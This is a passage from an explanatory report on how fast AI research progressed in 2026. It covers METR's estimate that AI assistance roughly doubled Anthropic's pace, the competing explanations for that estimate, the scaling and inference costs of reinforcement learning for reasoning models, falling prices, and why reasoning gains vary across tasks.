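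Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from the published report, but METR kept the right to disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the findings did depend on it, and that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

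The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR estimated that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered the redacted evidence and judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

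*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit that also covers AI risk, reports that almost every version of the analysis gave a result of around 2. If both accounts are right, the estimates near 1.1 must be exceptions.

Some of the acceleration appears only in models that the public can't use. METR's data included three, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz says that recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9 times, from about 1.7 times in an earlier Anthropic document. But in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of redrawn charts, forum user dprkay (2026) finds that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 were only 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same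 dates, or about three weeks of progress at the new pace of 29 points a year.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, this would mean that without AI assistance it would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR is much less certain about this share than about the acceleration itself. It also thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

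There is little public evidence for the 80% figure. Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at about the time the trend steepened, but other things could have changed then. Staff also reported large benefits in interviews and informal polls. Users of the most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR finds such reports hard to interpret.

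A gain of 12 times for researchers and a doubling of overall progress can both be true. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Overall progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply the whole increase. Suppose compute used to provide between a third and a half of progress. To double the total, methods would then have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast.
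2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important and only the researchers speed up, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of their speed. Discoveries that come 2 to 3 times as fast require researchers who work 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for today is about 10 times.

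Her result is close to the 12 times that staff reported, but the match is weak support because the calculation depends so heavily on its starting point. If overall progress were only 1.4 times as fast, the same first two steps would require researchers to work about 2.6 to 3.2 times as fast, and staff reports of 12 times would look much too high.

### A larger model or a steeper trend

80,000 Hours reports that Ord thinks the test scores support an acceleration to only about 1.4 times the old pace. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. A line fitted through the jump looks steeper than the underlying trend. Over a year, a jump worth about half a year of progress at the old pace would make an underlying rate of 1.4 times look like 1.9 times.

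METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. This doesn't rule out Ord's explanation, because a company can increase its compute at a steady average rate but use it in a few large steps. Progress will then be unusually fast in a year that contains one of those steps.

Anthropic's reports had earlier suggested that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump, but the newer internal models make it harder to believe that a jump explains everything. In an informal analysis produced with an AI model's help, dprkay allowed for both a jump at Mythos and a change in slope, and the later slope was still 1.63 times the earlier one. The exact figure depends on which models are included, but the result suggests that the jump accounts for only part of METR's estimate.

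Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, responds to Ord by pointing out that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. They were the only part of the analysis that Anthropic did not redact. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Outsiders can reasonably give METR's judgement some weight, but they can't check whether this evidence answers Ord's objection.

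### Catching up with OpenAI

Anthropic may also have been catching up with its competitors. When METR included other companies' models in the comparison, its estimate fell to 1.4 times, according to Lorica. METR suggests that Anthropic could have been behind before, or that its models were less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals'.

In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration in the industry's best scores was really an acceleration at OpenAI, which then led the field. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year, but their trend steepened in late 2025, also by about a factor of two. Perhaps Anthropic was simply late in getting the full benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody attributes OpenAI's earlier acceleration to help from AI agents, because agents were not good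 enough in 2024.

Epoch's table supports part of this account. Anthropic's best scores rose by about 12 points a year between Claude 2 in July 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, and by about 12.5 points a year from then until Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. OpenAI's rose by about 17.5 points a year between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

However, catching up with the industry's best models probably explains only part of a 1.9-fold acceleration. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 3.6 points behind GPT-5. If the best models elsewhere kept improving by 15 points a year and Anthropic closed that gap within a year, its scores would rise by 18.6 points, about 1.5 times its old pace. Reaching 1.9 times would take about 24 points. The estimate is rough because each score is uncertain by about 3 points and Anthropic's internal index may not match Epoch's scale.

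A late start with reinforcement learning could explain Anthropic both catching up with its competitors and improving faster than them. It would not explain why the methods took effect so late, given that Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, checked the catching-up explanation against public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but 80,000 Hours reports that he came away convinced by METR.

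### More money and more chips

Some sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind argue that rising investment, not AI assistance, is driving the gains, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, which an OpenAI employee wrote in a personal capacity. They point out that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' abilities, and they criticise the lack of rigorous public evidence.

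Fast growth in spending would explain fast progress, but it would explain an acceleration only if spending had also accelerated or become more productive. METR's public finding rules out faster growth in training compute, but a company with more chips can run more experiments and AI agents without making its largest training run any larger. METR's report on other possible limits, such as data and computing power for experiments, is partly redacted, so readers can't tell how much those inputs contributed.

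The effects of money and AI assistance are also hard to separate, because AI assistance costs money. If Anthropic doubles its spending on agents that write code, the resulting progress comes from both AI and a larger budget. It would help forecasters to know how much faster progress would be with better AI on the same budget, but the public part of METR's report doesn't include this.

### Whether the industry as a whole sped up again

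Public models across the industry do not show a clear second acceleration like the one at Anthropic. According to nostalgebraist, the industry's trend on the Epoch index has been roughly straight since it steepened in 2024. If the industry had also sped up a second time, progress would now be about four times as fast as before 2024, rather than about twice as fast.

Mowshowitz accepts METR's conclusion but says that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a step up at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. He doubted that view before METR's report and thinks the unreleased models rule it out. If he is right, the industry's trend may steepen as companies release models of this kind. Public data can't confirm that yet, and METR did not have comparable access to companies other than Anthropic.

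The industry can also appear to accelerate when no company has, if a faster-improving company takes the lead. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a similar effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing by 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's by about 10 times. Combined growth rose from 3.2 times in 2024 to 4.7 times in 2025, largely because the faster-growing company made up more of the total. The Epoch trend follows the best model from any company, so it will also steepen if a company that is improving faster takes the lead.

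### What earlier forecasts got wrong

Extending the long-run trend in METR's time horizons would have underestimated progress by early 2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a one-hour horizon in February 2025, which would have grown to about three and a half hours by February 2026 at the long-run doubling time. Even the low end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was higher than that.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong. The range METR considers plausible starts at 1.3 times, though its investigators had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

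Anthropic's own estimate was also lower. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI makes overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. In August 2026, the company reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private data, according to 80,000 Hours. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The index has a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so it can't establish on its own whether Anthropic has done so.

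Anthropic then changed its position. In its stock-market filing in early November, the company said it might "imminently meet" the threshold. 80,000 Hours reports that in a later filing Anthropic described the threshold as crossed, based on the current pace and on what it expects from its next models.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project released in 2025, looks less extreme in this comparison than many critics thought. In the scenario, a speed-up like the one METR found comes in early 2027, so real events would be a few months ahead. But the comparison covers only one milestone and depends on METR's central estimate. If Ord's figure of 1.4 is correct, Anthropic has not yet reached that milestone. Reaching it early would also be weak evidence about the scenario's later events, which include superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work) by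 the end of 2027.

The industry's trend has not flattened so far, although some forecasters, including Epoch AI in 2025, expected the gains from reasoning training to fade quickly. Epoch AI's prediction of a slowdown depends on how long developers can keep increasing the compute for reinforcement learning.

### The assumption behind very short timelines

Several researchers shortened their forecasts after METR's report. Greenblatt says it made him think superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely. Shlegeris gives about a one in three chance that AI companies build superintelligence within the next year. These views are not independent, because Greenblatt and Shlegeris both work at Redwood Research, Greenblatt helped Cotra with her modelling, and all three rely on the same report.

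The shortest forecasts require the acceleration to compound, with each better model speeding up work on the next by more than the previous one did. If the pace doubled and then stayed constant, the next two years would bring four years of progress at the old rate, which isn't enough to support those forecasts. Cotra likewise writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

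80,000 Hours gives an example in which two years' worth of progress takes one year, the next two years' worth takes six months, the next three months, and the next six weeks. The table compares this with a constant doubled pace, measuring both in years of progress at the old rate.

| Months since October 2025 | Constant doubled pace | Compounding pace |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 3 | 4 |
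| 21 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 22.5 | 3.75 | 8 |

After one year, both cases give the same amount of progress. By October 2027, the constant pace gives four years of progress, while the compounding formula gives an infinite amount. Real progress would hit some limit before then, so the formula can't predict a date. But it shows why people who agree about the past year can disagree so much about the next one.

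Whether progress compounds depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. A simple model makes the condition explicit. Let $S$ be how efficiently AI software uses computing power, $W$ the amount of research work and $g$ the growth rate of $S$:

$$g = c\,W^{u} S^{-v}$$

The exponent $u$ measures how much extra work helps, $v$ measures how quickly further improvements get harder, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose AI does most of the research and the amount of work it can do grows in proportion to $S$, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Then

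$$g = c'\,S^{u - v}$$

where $c'$ is another constant. Growth speeds up if $u$ is larger than $v$ and slows down if it is smaller. Under Cotra's assumption that research work and experiments are equally important, $u$ is 0.5, so progress compounds only if $v$ is below 0.5. More computing power for experiments would raise $c$ and could keep growth fast for a while even if $v$ is higher.

There are no agreed values for these exponents. Two METR researchers and seven other economists have worked through a series of simple models of how AI may accelerate AI research. METR (2026) introduced the series in July. In its investigation, METR saw no evidence that computing power, data or a lack of better algorithms would significantly hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. But the team changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in that assessment.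 At the time, AI was mainly assisting human researchers, so the condition in the model that AI does most of the research did not yet hold.

Data from 2027 should help to distinguish between the explanations. If Anthropic was late to benefit from reinforcement learning, its trend should stay roughly straight, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI assistance is compounding, Anthropic's trend should keep getting steeper, even between models with similar training budgets, and other companies that use equally capable agents should start to accelerate too.

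## What the gains cost and how long they can continue

How long reasoning models can keep improving at this pace depends partly on cost. A developer pays for reinforcement learning once per model, however many people use it, but pays for inference compute every time the model answers. If a training run costs $100 million and the model answers 10 billion questions, training adds one cent to each answer. A chain of thought that is 30 times as long makes each answer roughly 30 times as expensive, and having more users doesn't reduce that.

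### Why reasoning training could not keep growing tenfold

In May 2025, Epoch AI argued that the compute used for reasoning training would soon have to grow more slowly. An OpenAI chart had shown o3 with ten times the training compute of o1, which came out four months earlier. Epoch concluded that the chart counted only reasoning training, because an early version of o1 scored about 25% on the AIME with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute on the chart. A model with so little training in total would be very unlikely to score that high.

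Growing tenfold every four months means growing 1,000-fold in a year, but the compute used in the largest training runs was growing only about fourfold a year. Reasoning training is part of that total, so once it made up most of a run, it could grow no faster than the run itself. A tenfold increase would then take about 20 months instead of four.

OpenAI hadn't disclosed how much compute o1 or o3 used, so Epoch took DeepSeek-R1 as a guide, because its scores were close to o1's. Epoch put R1's reinforcement learning at about $6 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, at a cost of about $1 million. The largest training runs of the time used more than $10^{26}$. Taking $10^{26}$ as the total gives a starting share of 0.6%, and the rest is arithmetic:

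1. In four months, reasoning training grows 10 times and the largest runs grow $4^{1/3} \approx 1.59$ times. The share therefore grows 10 / 1.59 ≈ 6.3 times.
2. The share is 3.8% after four months and 24% after eight.
3. It reaches 100% when $0.006 \times 6.3^{t/4} = 1$, which gives $t \approx 11$ months.

This matches Epoch's conclusion that the two would meet within about a year, probably by 2026. Estimates of the starting share differ a lot, but a share ten times smaller would delay the date by only five months. Epoch's figure for R1 is about 20% of the cost of pre-training its base model, while Khatri and colleagues' estimate for R1-Zero was 3.75%. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra reached similar scores with reinforcement learning that cost less than 1% of its base model's pre-training, but it had first trained on reasoning written by R1.

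Epoch was less sure what would happen to the models' abilities. It thought progress might slow along with the growth in compute, or sooner if developers ran out of suitable problems. But it noted that much of the improvement so far could have come from better data and algorithms, in which case progress might continue.

### Whether the two met

At least one developer seems to have reached this point ahead of schedule. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) notes that a chart in xAI's July 2025 launch video for Grok 4 suggested the model's reinforcement learning had used as much compute as its pre-training. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close.

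Firmer numbers are available for Beam, an open model from Reflection AI. According to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's reinforcement learning ran for four weeks on 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips and generated more than 100 million attempts. Thanh Niên's *Xuất hiện mô hình AI 500 tỉ tham số* reports that pre-training took less than four weeks on 6,144 chips of the same type. Reinforcement learning therefore used at least 1.7 times as many chip-weeks as pre-training (42,000 versus fewer than 24,600).

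Chip time is a better measure of what the developer paid than of how many calculations the chips did, because writing attempts one token at a time uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. As a rough rule, each token needs a third more calculation in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, because the model has to write the token as well as learn from it. Beam's pre-training covered 23.8 trillion tokens, so 100 million attempts would have to average about 180,000 tokens each to need as much calculation. Long attempts at software tasks might reach that length, but attempts at short maths problems would not. Beam's reinforcement learning therefore cost more than its pre-training, but it may not have used more calculation.

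Beam isn't one of the leading models either. It scored 44.4 on the coding test DeepSWE, 29.8 points behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Help Net Security, *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests*, 2026). Beam shows that a developer can sensibly spend this much on reinforcement learning, not that OpenAI or Anthropic does. The evidence for OpenAI is only indirect. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o as their base model and that large gains came from increasing reinforcement learning compute. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

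Epoch's prediction about compute therefore looks roughly right, but progress in abilities hasn't slowed. The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have kept rising at about the pace they reached in 2024. A shortage of training problems hasn't stopped reinforcement learning so far, either. Help Net Security reports that Reflection used nearly a million training environments, and that Beam's browsing scores rose even during a training phase with no browsing tasks.

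Some experiments suggest that reinforcement learning should take a larger share of the compute budget as models grow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share rises from about 20% of total compute for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Results barely change near the best share, so a developer doesn't need to hit it exactly. Beam has hundreds of times as many parameters as these models, so these percentages aren't a reliable guide to its best share.

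Reflection AI also says that Beam's scores were still climbing when training ended, with "no sign of a plateau". Scores would show no plateau if they rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, but each further gain of the same size would then take ten times as much compute as the one before.

### How Ord compares training with thinking

In his paper, Ord examines how much reinforcement learning it takes to match the benefit of longer thinking. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots accuracy on the AIME against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against inference compute. Each horizontal axis is logarithmic and covers a factor of about 100.

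Accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 80% as inference compute increased 100-fold, but only from about 33% to 66% for the same increase in reinforcement learning compute. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, accuracy rises about half as steeply for reinforcement learning, so the same gain takes twice as many factors of ten. Ord therefore concludes that going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Multiplying reinforcement learning compute by $k$ raises accuracy about as much as multiplying inference compute by $\sqrt{k}$.

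The 10,000 figure is rounded. A rise of 33 points per 100-fold increase is 16.5 points per tenfold increase, so a 60-point rise would take 3.6 factors of ten, or about 4,300-fold. In OpenAI's later chart for o1 and o3, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over four factors of ten, which implies about 7,400-fold for 60 points. Both numbers are far above 100, so the difference hardly matters to the argument.

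Ord checked this against charts of how many tokens each model needed for a given score. If o3 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, it should match o1 with about a third of the tokens ($\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$), and it did. GPT-5 also needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench. This would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but OpenAI hasn't reported one, so the GPT-5 comparison is weaker support. Better data or a better base model could produce the same reduction.

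The charts may even overstate how much reinforcement learning helps. R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training. If o1's did too, some of the improvement credited to training in the first chart came from longer thinking.

### The end of cheap gains

While reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the training budget, its poor return didn't matter much. The table shows how each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning changes the total cost of training, with the cost of pre-training set to 1. Ord works out the first and third rows, and the same calculation gives the others.

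| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Total grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 → 0.1 | 1.01 → 1.1 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 → 1 | 1.1 → 2 | 1.8 |
| 1 → 10 | 2 → 11 | 5.5 |
| 10 → 100 | 11 → 101 | 9.2 |

Ord estimates that each row gives roughly the same benefit as thinking three times as long. The first requires 9% more training compute, while the last requires more than nine times as much. The first version of Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?*, from October 2025, allowed for one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 before further scaling would require large increases in total training compute. The November version allows for a tenfold or hundredfold increase.

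By Ord's own numbers, at least one expensive increase in training compute could still pay for itself if enough people use the model. In the third row, training compute grows from 2 to 11, so the developer spends an extra 4.5 times its old training budget. The new model needs only a third of the tokens for the same results, which cuts the inference bill by two thirds. The increase therefore breaks even if the inference bill over the model's lifetime would otherwise have been about 6.75 times the old training budget. Ord says that leading developers already spend more on running models than on training them, but he doesn't say how much more.

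Ord also estimates the compute needed for a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 through reinforcement learning alone. Each such jump took about 100 times as much pre-training compute. Two earlier studies suggest that a 100-fold increase in training compute is equivalent to a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute, and squaring that gives a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Ord calculates that such an increase from Grok 4's level would require five new data centres for every chip in xAI's existing data centre, and five years of the world's electricity.

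The millionfold figure is much less certain than the comparison between training and thinking. One of the two studies used board games, and a small error in a slope becomes a huge one when extrapolated over six orders of magnitude. But the conclusion would hold even if the figure were far too high, because a 1,000-fold increase from a point where reinforcement learning costs as much as pre-training would still multiply the total cost of training by about 500.

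### How much of the gain came from longer thinking

Ord concludes that most of the improvement from the first reasoning models came from longer thinking, and that most future gains from this approach will require far more tokens per answer. To test the first claim, he compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier Claude model it was probably built on. At the same number of tokens, the reasoning model did only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from chains of thought up to about 30 times as long.

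For the same pair of models, Epoch estimates a roughly equal split between training and thinking. This differs from Ord's estimate mainly because Ord compares the models at equal numbers of tokens, whereas Epoch attributed all of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gains with extended thinking off to training, even if the model was writing longer visible answers in that mode.

Dividing the credit is partly a matter of definition. A base model with room for 30 times as many tokens would not necessarily use them well, and reinforcement learning made the extra length productive. Ord acknowledges this and thinks it may be the most important legacy of reinforcement learning for language models. His point about cost holds however the credit is divided, because users still have to pay for the long chains of thought.

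Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* also objects that models now use far more compute per task partly because they do larger tasks. If an agent spends 100,000 tokens on a job that would take a person one hour and a million on a ten-hour job, the second job costs ten times as much, but the cost per hour of human work is the same. Redwood thinks most recent progress probably hasn't come from unsustainable spending on inference.

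Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as the horizons have grown. If a ten-hour job costs $1,000 in wages, the model costs about $30. The user also has to pay for failed attempts and for someone to find them. If a person needs an hour to check the result, that adds $100, more than three times the cost of the model.

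This is a strong argument against inferring from rising bills that AI will soon cost more than people. It is weaker against Ord's comparison, because his charts use the same AIME problems throughout, so larger tasks can't explain the extra tokens there.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026), a direct reply to Ord, agrees that more inference compute often seems the more efficient choice when a model can solve a task at all by thinking longer. But it says the data on reinforcement learning are thin, and that developers have probably made that training considerably more efficient since o1 and o3. Some public evidence supports this, such as the precision fix that raised Khatri and colleagues' estimated ceiling without a larger run. Ord's slopes describe OpenAI's methods in 2024 and early 2025, and a better method could change both the slope and the starting point.

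Epoch also objects that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, so a high price per answer may not last.

### Cheaper answers and bigger bills

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token, at equal performance, fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. This can overstate the saving, because reasoning models write more tokens per answer. If the price per token falls to a tenth and the model writes three times as many tokens, the cost of an answer falls only to three tenths of what it was.

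Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided this problem by calculating the cost of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest available prices, with data from April 2024 to late 2025. They then fitted this equation:

$$\log(\text{price}_{it}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log\frac{P_i}{1-P_i} + \beta_2 t$$

Here $\text{price}_{it}$ is the cost of running model $i$ on the benchmark at time $t$, and $P_i$ is the model's score. The term with $\beta_1$ accounts for better models costing more, so $\beta_2$ measures how fast the price changes at a fixed score. If the logarithms are natural and time is in years, a $\beta_2$ of −2 would mean the price falls by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$ each year.

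Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the price of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond and a mock AIME fell 5- to 10-fold a year. This estimate covers only models that no earlier model beat on both score and price. When they included all models, the decline was slower by almost a factor of two. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. For SWE-bench Verified, they had just 21 prices from 19 models, too few to rule out the possibility that prices did not fall.

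A falling price can reflect competition or cheaper chips as well as better models. Gundlach and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for open models. Any hosting company can offer these, so they should sell for close to what they cost to run. After dividing by the fall in hardware prices, they found about a threefold improvement a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

At these rates, the extra cost that worries Ord is temporary for any fixed level of ability. If a reasoning model costs 30 times as much per answer as its predecessor, and the price of that performance falls 5 to 10 times a year, the difference disappears in about 18 to 25 months. With only the threefold annual improvement from algorithms, it would take about three years.

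People who always use the best model don't get that saving. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose over the same period, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. The average cost of running SWE-bench Verified changed little, but for some models it reached thousands of dollars. Both trends matter for forecasts, because the cost of the best model affects how soon a new ability appears, and the falling price of an existing ability affects how soon it becomes cheap enough for routine use.

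The cost of running a single model also varies widely with its effort setting. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra cost $6.24 per task on its Intelligence Index at maximum effort and $1.42 at low effort. The average task took 22 minutes at maximum effort and under 4 minutes at low effort.

### Cheaper and better in November 2026

GPT-6.2 Astra appears to outperform GPT-6 Astra at a much lower cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam and 9 points higher on Terminal-Bench-Science, each at less than a third of the cost.

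Lower token prices explain part of this. OpenAI cut the price of a million input tokens from $10 to $8 and of a million output tokens from $50 to $40. The price of cached input, which is text the model has already processed, such as the earlier part of a long conversation, fell by 60%, to $0.40 per million tokens. Even if an agent's entire bill were for cached input, the new prices would only reduce it to 40% of the old one, so GPT-6.2 Astra must also have used fewer tokens to get below a third. In GDPval v2, OpenAI's test of professional projects, it produced 22% fewer output tokens than GPT-6 Astra and scored 6.2 points higher.

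OpenAI also claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost. This comparison is less even. IBTimes UK notes that the costs are estimates, and that Astra ran at "xhigh" effort while Fable ran at its maximum. GPT-6 Astra cost 4.4 times as much at its highest effort setting as at its lowest, so a one-step difference in effort probably explains only a small part of a 20-fold gap. Still, Fable might have scored nearly as well for much less money at a lower setting.

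The price of a given score can fall quickly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol outscored GPT-6 Astra on LifeVal, a test of everyday tasks, at about a seventh of the cost, less than three months after Astra came out. Gundlach and colleagues would expect a fall that large to take about a year. But OpenAI designed the test and chose which results to highlight, so the saving is probably near the high end of what users will find.

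These results suggest that further gains don't have to come from ever longer chains of thought. They are consistent with Ord's slopes, because he would also predict a threefold saving in tokens from ten times as much reinforcement learning. OpenAI hasn't said whether it trained the model for longer or found a better method. Only a better method would let it repeat the saving without spending much more on training.

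A shortage of chips could raise prices even if models keep getting more efficient. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* argues that a shortage is likely if current trends continue, especially for agents that work through very long texts. Epoch expects the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones, which may soon match today's best. OpenAI's November price cut goes against the forecast of higher prices, but it is one company's decision and weak evidence of what the chips cost.

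## Why gains differ from task to task

Reasoning models have improved most on tasks that take many steps and have answers software can check, such as contest mathematics and programming. They have improved least at recalling facts, locating photographs and writing fiction. There are four main explanations:

- Reinforcement learning needs a way to score attempts, so models improve most where software can check the answer.
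- Written steps help with tasks that break into steps, but not with tasks that depend on knowing a fact or recognising an image.
- Developers train most on the skills they sell.
- The tests themselves can hide or exaggerate a gain through their ceilings and scoring rules.

Programming fits all of these explanations, so it doesn't help much in choosing between them. Software can test code, programs take many steps to write, and developers sell coding tools. Tasks that fit only some of the explanations are more informative. A question about an obscure date, for example, has an answer that software can check but no steps to work through.

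### What written steps help with

Researchers knew before the first reasoning models that prompting a model to reason in steps helps only with some tasks. In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), Sprague, Yin and colleagues pooled results from more than 100 papers on this method, called chain-of-thought prompting. It raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic problems, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

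"To CoT or Not to CoT?" tested 14 models with and without step-by-step reasoning. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, up to 95% of the benefit from reasoning came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's answer. Much of the benefit came from carrying out a plan more accurately, but having an ordinary program carry out the plan worked better still.

Those results come from ordinary models with a changed prompt, and they are too narrow to show how reasoning models perform. In 2025, Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts and found gains of more than 5 percentage points on most of the benchmarks it tracked. DeepSeek's V4-Pro gained 16 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, when it could reason before answering, although many of those questions also involve calculation.

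GeoBench is one of the exceptions. The model sees a photograph and guesses its latitude and longitude, and reasoning models were hardly better at this than other models. Software can check each answer by measuring the distance between the guess and the true location, so a lack of checkable answers can't be the reason. Writing about the plants and road signs in a photograph probably adds little, because a model either recognises them or doesn't. Epoch suggests that weak image understanding and a lack of training effort both played a part.

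Reasoning models can still make gains on tasks that involve images. They did notably better on VPCT, in which a model looks at a drawing and predicts which bucket a falling ball will land in. This may be because following the ball from ramp to ramp takes a series of steps.

### Strong reasoning, weak recall

Two models can have similar reasoning ability but very different amounts of knowledge. This comparison of leading models from April 2026 uses scores, in per cent, from DeepSeek's report on V4.

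| Model | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3 | 75.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.0 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, Think Max | 90.1 | 57.9 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 differ by two or three of the 198 questions on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, but by 30 points on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions. V4-Pro scores lowest of the three on GPQA Diamond but well above GPT-5.4 on SimpleQA-Verified.

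Software can check short factual answers, so developers could use them for reinforcement learning. But this training can't teach a fact that the model never produces, and getting one answer right teaches it little about other questions. Unlike learning to check a sum, which helps with other sums, learning when one bridge opened doesn't help a model date another. A model therefore has to get most of its facts from pre-training or a search tool.

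Longer thinking can help a model recall facts it has only partly learned. V4-Pro scored almost 12 points higher on SimpleQA-Verified at Max than at High, perhaps because it considered several possible answers and rejected the less likely ones. This gain is large for a test of recall, but it still left the model 18 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Long tasks with few steps

If a task's difficulty comes from its steps, a longer task should be harder only when the extra length adds steps. Tests of video understanding are a good check because a question about an hour-long video can still be simple. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

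The model's score dropped by 14 points, far less than it would have if each minute of video were a separate step with an 81.7% chance of success. In that case, the model would have about a 0.01% chance of getting through 45 minutes and would have to guess.

Much of a long video may be irrelevant to the question, so METR also looked at CG-Bench, which marks the footage relevant to each question. METR ran the small model GPT-4o-mini on the benchmark's 3,000 questions. The success rate fell by about 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage (95% interval for the change: −2.1 to +0.3). METR suspects that the number of basic steps doesn't grow with the length of the video.

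### Time horizons in other fields

METR's comparison covers nine benchmarks, mostly with scores that others had already published. It used nearly the same logistic curve as for its own tasks, with an allowance for lucky guesses:

$$p = c + (1-c)\,\sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the chance of guessing correctly, such as 0.25 on a question with four options. As before, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function, $h$ is the 50% horizon, $t$ is the time a person needs and $\beta$ is the slope. When $c$ is above zero, $h$ is the task length at which the model would succeed half the time if it could not guess.

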